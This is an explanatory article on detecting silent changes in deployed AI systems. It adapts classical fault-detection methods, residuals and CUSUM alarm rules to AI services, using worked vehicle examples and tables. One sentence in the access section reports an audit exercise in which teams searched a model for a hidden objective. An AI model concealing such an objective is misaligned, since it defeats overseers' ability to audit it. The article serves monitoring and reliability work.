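# Detecting silent changes in deployed AI systems

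## What can change in a deployed AI system, and where fault detection comes from

A silent change in a deployed AI system is a change in its behaviour that triggers no error and that the people relying on it are not told about. For example, a service may keep its name and answer every request promptly and plausibly, but give worse replies than it did a month ago. Engineers who look after aircraft, engines and chemical plants have worked on a similar problem, called fault detection and isolation, since about 1970. They compare what a machine does with what a model of the healthy machine predicts, and treat a lasting difference as a sign that something inside the machine has changed.

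Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, give a hypothetical but ordinary example. A company runs a service that searches a document collection and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Within two weeks, the search index is rebuilt with a new embedding model (the component that turns text into vectors so that a search can compare meanings), the filter on answers is made stricter, and the model's standing instructions change. The answers get worse, but the dashboards show normal response times and error rates, and nobody has kept a record of what good answers looked like. The team may learn of the problem only when complaints pile up. Ordinary software tends to fail more visibly, because a mismatched component stops the program from compiling or halts it with a message that points to the cause.

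*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. The response times and error counts on those dashboards cover only operational monitoring.

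### The chain of components

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a deployed system as a model together with its data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and interactions with other systems. When looking for changes, it helps to lay out the technical parts as a chain: inputs, harness, weights, serving software, hardware and outputs.

Inputs are what the system receives from outside, such as users' questions, documents or sensor readings. The harness is the software around the model. It adds the system prompt (the standing instructions), fetches stored memories and documents, offers tools such as web search, and sets defaults. The weights are the numbers that training produced. Serving software loads the weights, distributes requests and translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for the hardware, mostly graphics processors. The output may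 pass through a filter before a person reads it or an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks) acts on it.

Any layer of a deployed AI system can change while the others stay the same, and changes in the lower layers are easy to overlook. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, changes a model's arithmetic even if its name stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus note that it can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning. A routing rule can send traffic to another model version without changing any model file. A new graphics processor driver can alter results even when the weights are identical.

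A deployed AI system can change in many places. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects and traced 11,508 packages on which those projects depend, about 392 million lines of code in all. For every line an operator chose directly, dependencies added nearly four more. Any of these parts could change, though most probably never affect an answer. The parts also depend on one another in ways that no file records. For example, a prompt that suits one model's output format may break with that model's successor. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed.

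### Why a model with fixed weights still has dynamics

Fault detection grew up around dynamic systems, so it matters whether an AI system is one. In control engineering, dynamics means the rule by which inputs and internal state together produce the output and the next state. With u for the input, x for the state and y for the output at step t:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t))

For an aircraft, x includes pitch and speed, u gives the positions of the control surfaces, and y gives the instrument readings. A jammed control surface changes f, and a biased instrument changes g.

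A language model that answers a single isolated question has hardly any state x worth tracking between requests. Its weights map a text to probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the same text gives the same probabilities each time, apart from small numerical differences. In a conversation, x is the transcript so far, because the harness feeds earlier turns back in, including the model's own replies. Memory carries x over from one conversation to the next. Tools extend x outside the system, since an agent may write a file on Monday and read it on Tuesday. Pan and colleagues make this point about persistent agents, whose later behaviour depends on stored task lists, permissions, credentials and the effects they have already had on the outside world.

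In this notation, f and g stand for the weights, harness, serving software and hardware taken together. The effects of a fault in them can persist in the state after the fault is repaired. Suppose a misconfigured server garbles an agent's notes for one afternoon. After engineers repair the server, the agent continues to act on the garbled notes, but a test that starts from an empty conversation would not detect the problem. Models also usually draw each token at random from their probabilities, so two runs from the same state can differ without any fault.

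### Fault, failure, disturbance and silent change

Early papers used these words loosely, often calling any defect a "failure". Isermann (2011), in *Terminology in fault detection and diagnosis*, credits the present definitions to a coordinated effort in SAFEPROCESS, a technical committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control.

A fault is an unwanted change in a part of the system, such as a gyroscope starting to read slightly too high. The committee defines it as an unpermitted departure of some property from its acceptable or usual condition. A failure is the loss of a required function, such as an autopilot's ability to hold the aircraft level. A disturbance is an outside influence that changes the observations but not the system itself, such as a gust hitting an aircraft or a wave of exam questions reaching a chatbot in June.

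Silent changes overlap only partly with faults, since a crash is a fault but isn't silent, and an unannounced improvement is silent but hardly a fault. The committee's condition about permission also raises the question of whose permission counts, which aircraft builders seldom face. A provider that replaces a model on purpose sees the change as maintenance, but a customer whose prompts and filters fitted the old model sees part of its own system depart from the usual condition without its agreement.

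### Four cases

Degradation means that a part of the system does its job less well than before, without anyone intending it. For example, an operator might update the embedding model and forget to rebuild the search index. The new model then turns questions into vectors, but the stored documents still have vectors from the old model, so the nearest vectors no longer belong to the most relevant passages. The search still returns passages, and the language model still writes a fluent answer from them.

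A system's inputs can shift while all its components stay the same. Pan and colleagues list new users, sensors and policies among the causes. For example, an image classifier that a clinic tested with one camera may make more errors with the next, even though its weights haven't changed. In the vocabulary above, this shift is a disturbance, but the errors still affect patients, and rolling back the software will not correct them.

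A widely cited example of an undisclosed update involves GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog. A drop on one narrow task is weak evidence that a model has become worse overall, since an update can reduce performance on that task and improve it on others. But for a customer who relied on that task, a component had failed. Such a customer can restore its own earlier prompts and filters, but not a model that the provider no longer serves.

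A system's capabilities can change without impairing anything. Pan and colleagues discuss self-evolving systems, which use experience to make lasting changes to their own parameters. These changes can alter both how the systems perform and how they continue to improve. A monitor built to catch losses is not designed to flag a new ability, even though the system's permissions and safeguards were designed for its old limits. Pan and colleagues propose treating each retained self-update as a repair, with its own version number, and requalifying the system afterwards.

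### From spare sensors to analytical redundancy

The traditional protection against a faulty part is a spare. Designers fit three identical sensors and use a majority vote to overrule any one that disagrees with the other two. With only two sensors, a disagreement would reveal a fault but not which sensor was wrong. This redundancy adds expense, weight and bulk for every quantity it protects, and it relies on the copies failing independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a vote among copies of one language model is likely to offer less protection than a vote among sensors.

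Three gyroscopes at right angles measure a body's rotation about three axes, and triplicating them would take nine. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, Beard (1971) looked for an arrangement that needs fewer. A fourth gyroscope parallel to one of the three can replace only that one, but a fourth tilted to pick up a share of all three rotations can replace any of them. If it is tilted equally towards all three axes, the first three readings in a healthy set add up to √3 times the fourth, within measurement noise. A mismatch shows that some gyroscope is faulty but not which one. A fifth gyroscope, suitably tilted, adds a second relation, and each faulty gyroscope then upsets the two relations in a different proportion, which identifies it.

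Beard also used a model in place of the spare instruments others had used. His detection filter runs a model of the plant alongside the plant and produces error signals that indicate where a failure or change lies. He showed that one can always construct a filter to detect any single failure or change in the observable part of a linear system's dynamics. He was interested in changes in dynamic behaviour because they are subtler than the loss of a component, and spare parts offer little protection against them.

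Two of his assumptions fit AI badly. He assumed linear systems, but neural networks are nonlinear. He also assumed a completely reliable data processor, which was reasonable for a computer that monitored gyroscopes and thrusters, but in an AI system the data processing itself may be faulty.

In engineering, analytical redundancy means checking measurements against each other using known relations between them, instead of duplicating hardware. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983) stated in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* that all failure detection methods rely on such relations, explicitly or implicitly. If they are right, detecting a silent change in an AI system requires first finding something that stays true as long as the system is working correctly.

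Alan Willsky of MIT had by then brought the methods together in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1976). They included filters that react to particular failures and statistical tests on the difference between measurement and prediction. The mathematics was mostly for linear systems, but Willsky wrote in the November 1975 report version that he expected the basic ideas to extend to nonlinear ones. His group tried one method on a simplified model of the F-8 jet. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, Bueno, Chow and colleagues simulated brief jumps and lasting offsets in the aircraft's motion and in its sensors. They detected most of the failures immediately and some of the smallest only after a delay. They had not yet established how well the detector would work if the aircraft flew in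 a different flight condition from the one its model described.

Others applied the approach to jet engines, leak detection and, with a 1978 book by Himmelblau, chemical plants. The International Federation of Automatic Control held its first symposium on the subject in 1991. No model of a real plant is perfectly accurate, so much of the later work concerned models that are partly wrong. The difficulty is worse with language models, because nobody has a short set of equations for what a healthy one will answer. A monitor has to rely instead on a baseline, which is a stored record or model of earlier healthy behaviour.

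### Who is watching, and what they can see

Engineers traditionally divide the work into detection, isolation and recovery. Detection establishes that a change has happened, and when. Isolation finds the part responsible. Recovery returns the system to an acceptable condition, for instance by switching to a spare or to a restricted safe mode, or, as Beard proposed, by redesigning the control loop around the broken part. Completing one task does not ensure that the next can be completed. The team with the document search can tell from complaints that its answers have got worse and still have three possible causes to consider, while the customer of a hosted model may know exactly what changed and be unable to undo it.

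How much an observer can detect depends on their access, and nobody can see the whole chain. Rao and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring. The table shows the access each observer usually has, which contracts and laws can widen or narrow.

| Observer | Can observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
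| Developer of the model | Weights, internal activations, training records, its own test results | Customers' prompts, tools and purposes; whether an answer served the user |
| Hosting company | Serving software, routing, hardware errors, traffic | How the weights came about; whether answers are correct for the task |
| Customer | Its own inputs, harness and outputs; users' complaints; sometimes token probabilities | Weights, serving settings, hardware, the timing of updates |
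| Regulator | Documents, incident reports, replies to its own test queries | Day-to-day traffic and internal changes between reports |
| The system itself | The current conversation, stored memory, results from tools | Its weights, serving software and hardware, except through their effects |

An AI system checking itself for changes would have to use the same components that may have changed. For outside observers, the obstacle is more often a lack of access. Rao and colleagues mention an exercise in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. Pooling what each party knows would help, but activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

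## Residuals: comparing a system with a model of its healthy self

A residual is the difference between what a system does and what a model of the healthy system predicts. It should stay near zero while the system is healthy, whatever the system is used for, and move away from zero after a fault. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky (1984) divided fault detection into computing residuals and deciding from them whether something has gone wrong. They argued that designers can build the residuals in a way that makes a detector tolerate an inaccurate model.

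### A vehicle with three possible faults

Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, his MIT thesis, used a moving vehicle as a small example. With convenient numbers, its equation is

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k)

Here x(k) is the speed at step k, and u(k) is the push the driver commands from the engine. Friction and drag remove a tenth of the speed at each step. Under a constant push of 1, the speed settles at 10, where the push adds as much speed as friction and drag remove. The speedometer reading y(k) equals x(k) as long as the speedometer is healthy.

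In a healthy vehicle, then, each reading should equal 0.9 times the previous reading plus the previous command. The residual is whatever is left over:

r(k) = y(k) − 0.9y(k−1) − u(k−1)

This residual is zero at every speed and for every command, as long as the vehicle behaves as the model describes. Three faults change it in different ways.

Suppose the speedometer begins to read too high by s. At the first wrong reading, y(k) contains the error and y(k−1) does not, so the residual is s. One step later both readings contain it, so the residual drops by nine tenths, to s − 0.9s = 0.1s, and stays there.

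Suppose instead that the engine delivers only 80% of the commanded push. The speed becomes 0.9x(k−1) + 0.8u(k−1), and the residual is −0.2u(k−1). The residual is zero while the vehicle coasts, because u is zero.

Finally, suppose a dragging brake lowers the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.8. Then

r(k) = 0.8x(k−1) + u(k−1) − 0.9x(k−1) − u(k−1) = −0.1x(k−1)

At speed 10 the residual is −1. When the vehicle is parked, x is zero, so the residual stays zero however long the monitor runs. The monitor can detect a change in the dynamics only when the system does something that the change affects. Likewise, a language model that has become worse at arithmetic shows no difference until someone gives it arithmetic to do.

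### Parity relations, observers and parameter estimation

The formula for r(k) is a parity relation, a combination of measurements and commands that equals zero in a healthy system. Potter and Suman had studied such relations among sensors read at the same instant, like Beard's tilted gyroscopes. Chow extended them to readings taken at different times, which he called temporal redundancy. This lets a monitor check a single speedometer against the engine commands. It can also reveal a weak engine, which comparing sensors with one another cannot do. However, the monitor now depends on an accurate model of the dynamics.

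The monitor can also use the same equation to compute a residual by simulation. It takes one reading at the start, then runs the model forward on the commands alone and subtracts the simulated speed from each new reading. Because later readings never enter the simulation, a speedometer error stays visible at its full size s. But noise and errors in the model build up. If the healthy coefficient were really 0.89, the speed under a push of 1 would settle near 9.1 instead of 10. The parity residual would be only −0.09, but the simulation residual would be −0.9 even though the vehicle was healthy.

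An observer is a compromise. It runs the same simulation but corrects it at each step by a fraction h of the latest residual:

x̂(k+1) = 0.9x̂(k) + u(k) + h·r(k), where r(k) = y(k) − x̂(k)

With h = 0 this is the plain simulation. With h = 0.9 the prediction reduces to 0.9y(k) + u(k), and the residual is the parity residual. For values in between, each residual equals the current parity residual plus (0.9 − h) times the observer's previous residual. The observer therefore uses the same information as the parity check, but its residual also depends on earlier parity residuals.

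This holds well beyond the vehicle. In *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, Nyberg and Nielsen showed that every linear residual generator contains a parity relation, and that the designer's only other choice is how to filter it. In *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, Gustafsson (2005) found that parity relations are more or less equivalent to the Kalman filter, an observer whose gain suits the noise.

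Parameter estimation goes about it differently. It fits the coefficients afresh to recent data and compares them with their healthy values. For the vehicle, the monitor would fit

y(k) = a·y(k−1) + b·u(k−1)

and check whether a is still 0.9 and b still 1. A weak engine gives b = 0.8 and a dragging brake gives a = 0.8, so the result points towards the part responsible. But the fit needs varied data. If the driver holds the push at 1 with the weak engine, the speed settles at 8, and every data point then repeats the same equation, 8 = 8a + b. The true pair a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 satisfies it, but so does a = 0.875 and b = 1, which would mean a healthy engine and a slightly dragging brake.

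The table compares the methods on a vehicle that was travelling at speed 10 under a constant push of 1 when the fault began. The last column assumes the driver then varies the push and the fit allows for a constant offset.

| Fault | Parity residual | Simulation residual | Observer residual (h = 0.4) | Parameter estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedometer reads 1 too high | 1 once, then 0.1 | 1 | 1, falling to 0.2 | a = 0.9, b = 1, offset 0.1 |
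| Engine delivers 80% | −0.2 | −0.2, growing to −2 | −0.2, growing to −0.4 | a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
| Brake drags, coefficient 0.8 | −1, shrinking to −0.5 | −1, growing to −5 | −1, reaching about −1.5, then back to −1 | a = 0.8, b = 1 |

In practice engineers combine the methods. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) described a monitor for the electric motor that operates the cabin-pressure valve of a passenger aircraft. It used four measured signals to estimate three physical parameters, including electrical resistance and friction, and to compute four parity residuals. Together these distinguished ten faults. The methods overlapped, since changes in the motor's parameters also moved some parity residuals, and sensor offsets moved some parameter estimates. For periods when the input voltage hardly varies, Isermann recommended relying on the parity residuals alone, then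 briefly adding a test signal to the voltage to identify the fault.

### Additive and parametric faults

The speedometer error is an additive fault because it adds the same amount to the reading whatever the vehicle is doing. The weak engine and the dragging brake are parametric faults (Isermann calls them multiplicative). They change a coefficient, so their effect is the change multiplied by another quantity, such as the push or the speed.

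One can always rewrite a parametric fault as an additive one. The brake fault becomes an extra input f(k) = −0.1x(k), and much of the mathematical theory treats faults as extra inputs of this kind. But this form makes it easy to miss that f depends on the speed and is zero when the speed is zero. In an AI system, a serving bug that appends a stray character to every reply is close to an additive fault, and almost any test input would reveal it. Storing the weights at lower precision is a parametric change, so its effect depends on the input, and on many inputs the final answer will be the same.

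Additive faults can go unnoticed when their effect on the residual is brief. The speedometer error left a lasting residual of 0.1s only because drag removes a tenth of the speed at each step. Without drag, the coefficient would be 1 and the error would cancel completely from the second step, so a monitor that missed the first step would have no further chance to detect it. Nyberg, in *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems*, calls a constant fault weakly detectable if it leaves only a short pulse in any residual, however the filter is designed. For an inverted pendulum with three sensors, Nyberg and Nielsen settled a question left open by earlier work, proving that no residual generator can turn a constant fault in the first sensor into a lasting signal.

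A monitor of an AI service has the same weakness if it compares each day's answers with the previous day's. A sudden, permanent change then shows up on only one day, and a slow decline may never produce a noticeable difference. Comparing answers with a fixed baseline avoids both problems, but the operator then has to decide when a legitimate update calls for a new baseline.

### When a fault can be separated from a disturbance

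The example has so far left out wind, which pushes the vehicle by an unknown amount d(k) at each step. Suppose a tailwind adds s to the speed in one gust and then 0.1s at every later step, enough to offset the extra drag. The vehicle actually travels faster by s, and the residual is s once and 0.1s thereafter. A speedometer that reads too high by s produces the same record. With only one speedometer and wind that can blow in any pattern, no calculation can distinguish the tailwind from the speedometer error.

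Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, gives the general condition. Leaving noise aside, write the measurements of a linear system as

y = Gu·u + Gd·d + Gf·f

where u stands for the known commands, d for the disturbances and f for the faults. Each matrix G describes how its inputs affect the measurements over time, with one row per measurement and one column per input. The monitor knows u and can subtract its effect. It doesn't know d, so it has to combine measurements in a way that makes the disturbances cancel. A residual that responds to fault j and to no disturbance exists if and only if

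rank [Gd Gf,j] > rank Gd

Gf,j is the column of Gf for fault j. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns among its columns. Adding the fault's column to the disturbance columns raises the rank exactly when the fault leaves a pattern in the measurements that no mixture of disturbances can reproduce.

A second speedometer shows how this works. The wind changes both readings equally, so its column is proportional to (1, 1). An error in the first speedometer has the column (1, 0). Together, the two columns have rank 2 instead of 1, and the residual y1 − y2 cancels the wind's effect but keeps the error. A weak engine slows the vehicle just as a headwind does, so its column is also proportional to (1, 1) and the rank stays at 1. More speedometers would not help separate the two, but a torque sensor on the drive shaft would, because the wind does not alter the torque that the engine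 produces.

Varga notes that the condition generally holds when there are more measurements than disturbances. The weak engine has two measurements and one disturbance, but it is an exception because the fault and the disturbance act at the same point. The same problem can easily arise in monitoring AI systems. A company may track both user ratings and complaints, but harder questions and a worse model can each lower ratings and raise complaints. Probe inputs, the fixed inputs that a monitor sends repeatedly, serve the same purpose as the torque sensor because a change in what users ask does not affect them.

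Noise doesn't alter the condition, but it hides faults below a certain size. Errors in the healthy model are more troublesome. Lou and colleagues considered two sensors whose readings should satisfy y2 = αy1, where the designer knows the ratio α only approximately. If the designer assumes 1 and the true ratio is 1.02, the residual y2 − y1 at speed 10 is 0.2 even without a fault. A fault detector is designed to amplify small discrepancies, so it also amplifies any modelling error that resembles a fault.

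Chow's remedy was to build residuals on the relations engineers know best. The definition of acceleration relates an aircraft's speed and acceleration exactly. Aerodynamics also relates them, but engineers know that relation only from measurements, and rather inaccurately. A residual built on the definition remains valid when the aerodynamic data are wrong. For a language model, the best-known relation is probably that the same weights, given the same input and random numbers, should produce nearly the same output, while it is much less certain what a good answer looks like.

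### Stored answers as the healthy model

A language model has no equation like the vehicle's. The simplest substitute is a file of answers that the system gave to probe inputs while it was presumably healthy. The residual is then the difference between the stored answers and the system's new answers to the same probe inputs.

The choice of probe inputs matters a great deal because some inputs hide a change, just as a parked vehicle hides a dragging brake. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, analysed the first token of a model's reply. A model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the conversion favours the highest score, and near zero almost all the probability goes to the leading token. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and a change to the model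 raises one token's score by 0.1 relative to its only rival. If the two were tied, that token's probability jumps from 50% to 73%. If it was already 2 points ahead, its probability was above 99.9999% before the change and remains so.

Chauvin and colleagues call inputs with tied leading tokens border inputs. They proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change grows without limit on a border input and shrinks to nothing on an ordinary one. They then tested the idea on nine open-weight models, using 50 stored answers for each input and comparing three new answers to each of five inputs. For models altered by one step of further training, the test reached an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing.)

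If a service returns log probabilities, the baseline can store these instead of sampled answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a single step of further training using one input token and one output token. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities on request.

Stored answers require few resources and no access to the weights, but they describe the system only at the points where someone tested it. A border input is sensitive to almost any change, which makes it good for detecting changes, but a shift in its first token doesn't show whether the model has become worse at anything users need. Border inputs also go out of date. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other input to be one for a different model, so a customer has to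 search for new ones after every announced upgrade.

### An archived copy of the weights

A copy of the healthy weights can predict the answer to any input, including real traffic. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this into a residual in the strict sense. A verifier feeds a prompt and the delivered reply through a trusted copy of the model, which yields the scores ℓ for every token position in one pass. The provider and the verifier share the seed of the random number generator, so the copy can repeat the provider's random draw. The sampler adds random noise g, multiplied by the temperature T, to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the copy would have picked token a and the provider delivered token b, the residual at that position is

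δ = (ℓ[a] + T·g[a]) − (ℓ[b] + T·g[b])

This is zero whenever the two tokens agree, which happened at more than 98% of positions when the provider was running the model correctly. Averaging δ over 300 tokens identified a model whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, because slightly misconfigured models often still produced the expected token more than 95% of the time. A reduction in the precision of the model's working memory of the conversation, for example, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

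The comparison is difficult because even healthy copies of a model don't agree perfectly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same model with the same input and seed can give different outputs on different graphics processors, so a mismatch does not prove that the provider did anything wrong. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same software processed one input 1,000 times, always choosing the top-scoring token, and produced 80 different outputs.

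Someone therefore has to decide which variation counts as healthy. For one of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues studied, running the supposedly identical model in a widely used software library produced deviations about as large as those from the reduced-precision memory. They left that library out of their main definition of normal behaviour, but acknowledged that users may define it differently. A wide definition hides small faults. When they included variation between processors in the healthy range for that model, their standard measure could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

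Better records can remove much of this uncertainty. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates replays that match to the last bit, which makes verification a pass-or-fail test. These replays require the provider to report the hardware, the software versions, how the model is split across processors, and how many requests are processed together at each moment.

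Only someone who holds the weights can run a replay, so customers of proprietary models cannot. Even a perfect replay shows only whether the service performed the specified computation. If the law changes and users ask about the new rules, the archived copy gives the same outdated answer as the deployed model, so the residual is zero.

### A second model, or a statistical profile

A different model can replace the copy. An operator might send a sample of requests to a model from another developer and record how often its answers disagree with the deployed model's. This needs no access to the deployed model's weights, and it can reveal errors that an archived copy would repeat.

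But a second model predicts the first one's exact behaviour poorly. In the border-input result, two providers serving the same model tended to share border inputs, while different models did not. The comparison therefore has to be coarse, such as checking whether two answers to a calculation agree, and some disagreement is normal. As with a pair of sensors, a rise in disagreement does not show which model is at fault. If the second model is also a hosted service, it may have changed silently itself. And when both models make the same mistake, as related models often do, the residual stays at zero.

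When nobody can predict a system's individual answers, its behavior can still be compared with a statistical profile of how it normally behaves. Chemical engineers have long worked this way, because they sometimes measure thousands of variables and have no usable equations for them. Gustafsson described a range of methods, from residuals derived from known equations, through equations estimated from data, to principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of variables that normally vary together and treats a departure from them as a residual. It can be used without knowing which variables are inputs and which are outputs. For a language model, the variables might include reply length, refusal rate and how often the model calls a tool.

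Such profiles can expose large differences. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies that served the open-weight model Kimi K2, some of which reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on simple statistics of tool use. However, very different systems can share the same averages. In one of their own experiments, they reduced a model's precision and then adjusted its temperature until its replies were, on average, as probable under the reference model as healthy replies. A detector that relied on that average then did little better than guessing, while the token-by-token comparison with the copy still worked. A profile of live traffic also depends on who is using the system, so, in the terms of the rank condition, a new group of customers may have the same column as a fault.

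### When the baseline was already faulty

All four substitutes assume that the system was healthy when someone recorded the baseline. If the brake was already dragging when an engineer measured the vehicle, the engineer would write 0.8 into the model, and the residual would be zero for as long as the brake dragged. After a mechanic repaired the brake, the residual would be +0.1x(k−1), and the monitor would report the repair as a fault.

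A customer could easily record a baseline from an AI service that is already faulty. In 2025 a bug in Anthropic's serving software went undetected for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some English prompts received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Chauvin and colleagues note that the infrastructure bugs of that period affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A customer who recorded a baseline in those weeks could have saved damaged answers as examples of healthy behavior. An archived copy of the weights would have avoided this problem because the weights were sound, but it would not have helped if the damage had occurred in training.

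Comparing a system with its own past can't reveal a fault that was there from the start, so some of the probe inputs should have answers that the operator can check independently, such as calculations or programs with tests. Baselines from several dates also help. If they disagree, the operator learns that one of them is a bad reference, but needs an outside standard to find out which.

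## When a residual should raise an alarm

Even a healthy system's residual is seldom exactly zero. Sensors are noisy, and a language model that samples its tokens at random may pass a test question one day and fail it the next. A monitor therefore needs a rule for how large a residual, or how long a run of small ones, justifies an alarm.

Suppose a company regularly sends its AI service test questions with known answers, drawn at random from a large pool, and the healthy service passes 90% of them. An ordinary significance test, which is reasonable for a single decision, would raise an alarm if a healthy service had less than a 5% chance of doing at least as badly as it did on the latest batch. If the company repeats this test every hour on new questions, a healthy service triggers an average of 1.2 false alarms a day, and the chance of a week without one is about 1 in 5,500. Lowering the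 significance level to 0.1% still leaves about nine false alarms a year for every quantity the company watches. Pooling all the results so far and retesting the total each hour doesn't solve the problem either, because random fluctuations will cross any fixed significance level if the testing goes on long enough.

The tighter test also misses more real changes. A fall from 90% to 87% would almost never stand out in a single hour's batch, and a test that starts afresh each hour doesn't combine evidence across hours.

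The same arithmetic applies on much shorter timescales. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied detectors that read a model's reply token by token and raise an alarm when the model starts to make things up. A typical reply had about 120 tokens, so limiting false alarms to 1% of replies without hallucinations requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 tokens.

Statisticians therefore describe a continuous monitor by two other numbers. The average run length is the mean number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Lowering the threshold shortens both, and Pan and colleagues note that the right balance depends on the consequences of false alarms and late detection.

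### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that adds up evidence over time, now known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum. It needs two descriptions of the observations: the probability p0(x) that the healthy system produces result x, and the probability p1(x) that the changed system does. After each observation x(k), the monitor updates a running score:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + ln[p1(x(k)) / p0(x(k))]), starting from S(0) = 0

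The detector raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold. The score is based on the log likelihood ratio, which is positive when a result is more probable after the change and negative when it is more probable from a healthy system.

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 60%. A pass adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 to the score. A failure is four times as likely after the change, so it adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. If the first six results are pass, pass, failure, pass, failure, failure, the score goes 0, 0, 1.39, 0.98, 2.37, 3.75.

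While the service is healthy, each question lowers the score by 0.23 on average, and the max in the formula stops it at zero. Without that floor, the score would be near −226 after a thousand questions, and after a fault it would have to climb all the way back before the monitor could react. If the pass rate falls to 60%, each question raises the score by 0.31 on average. With a threshold of 11.5, nine failures in a row are enough to raise an alarm, and so is a longer stretch with some passes in between.

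### How fast a monitor can react

The average gain after the change, 0.31 in this example, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the changed and the healthy distribution:

D(P1‖P0) = Σ p1(x) ln[p1(x) / p0(x)]

The sum runs over all possible results x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and a threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired average run length is high enough to achieve that run length. This gives the approximation

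delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

For one false alarm per 100,000 questions, the numerator is 11.5. In the last row of the table, a fault affects 1% of requests and raises their failure rate by 30 percentage points, so the overall pass rate falls by 0.3 points.

| Pass rate after the change | D | Delay with one false alarm per 100,000 questions | Delay with one per 1,000,000 | Time to the alarm at 100 questions a day (one false alarm per 100,000) |
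|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.311 | 37 | 44 | Under a day |
| 87% | 0.0046 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 25 days |
| 89.7% | 0.00005 | 230,000 | 280,000 | Over 6 years |

For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the fall in the pass rate, so a fall one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many questions to detect. By contrast, making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only 20%.

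A company that can guess which requests a fault might affect can detect it far sooner than the last row shows. Suppose it sorts requests into 100 equal groups, perhaps by language or customer, and keeps a separate CUSUM for each. If each CUSUM has an average run length of 100,000 questions from its own group, the company still gets one false alarm per 100,000 questions overall. If one group contains exactly the affected requests, its score reaches the threshold after about 37 of that group's questions, or 3,700 in total. If the affected requests are spread across many groups, most of this advantage disappears.

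When the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same average run length. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured this as the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable results. He showed that, among all rules with at least a given average run length, CUSUM approaches the shortest such delay as the run length grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at every run length. However, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, point out that no rule is fastest for every possible moment of change. The related Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times instead of taking the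 largest, reacts faster than CUSUM to changes that come late.

Real detectors can be much slower than the formula suggests, because someone has to estimate p0 and p1. For hallucinations, Itkin calculated a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations it caught, but it caught fewer than a third of them. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens when the missed ones were included. Much of the gap came from the learned score, which used less than a quarter of the divergence available in the data.

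### Changes of unknown size

CUSUM also requires a guess about how the system will behave after the change. If the score is tuned to detect a fall in the pass rate to 60%, it still decreases on average while the actual rate is above about 77%. A fall to 87% would therefore trigger an alarm only if there were a chance run of failures.

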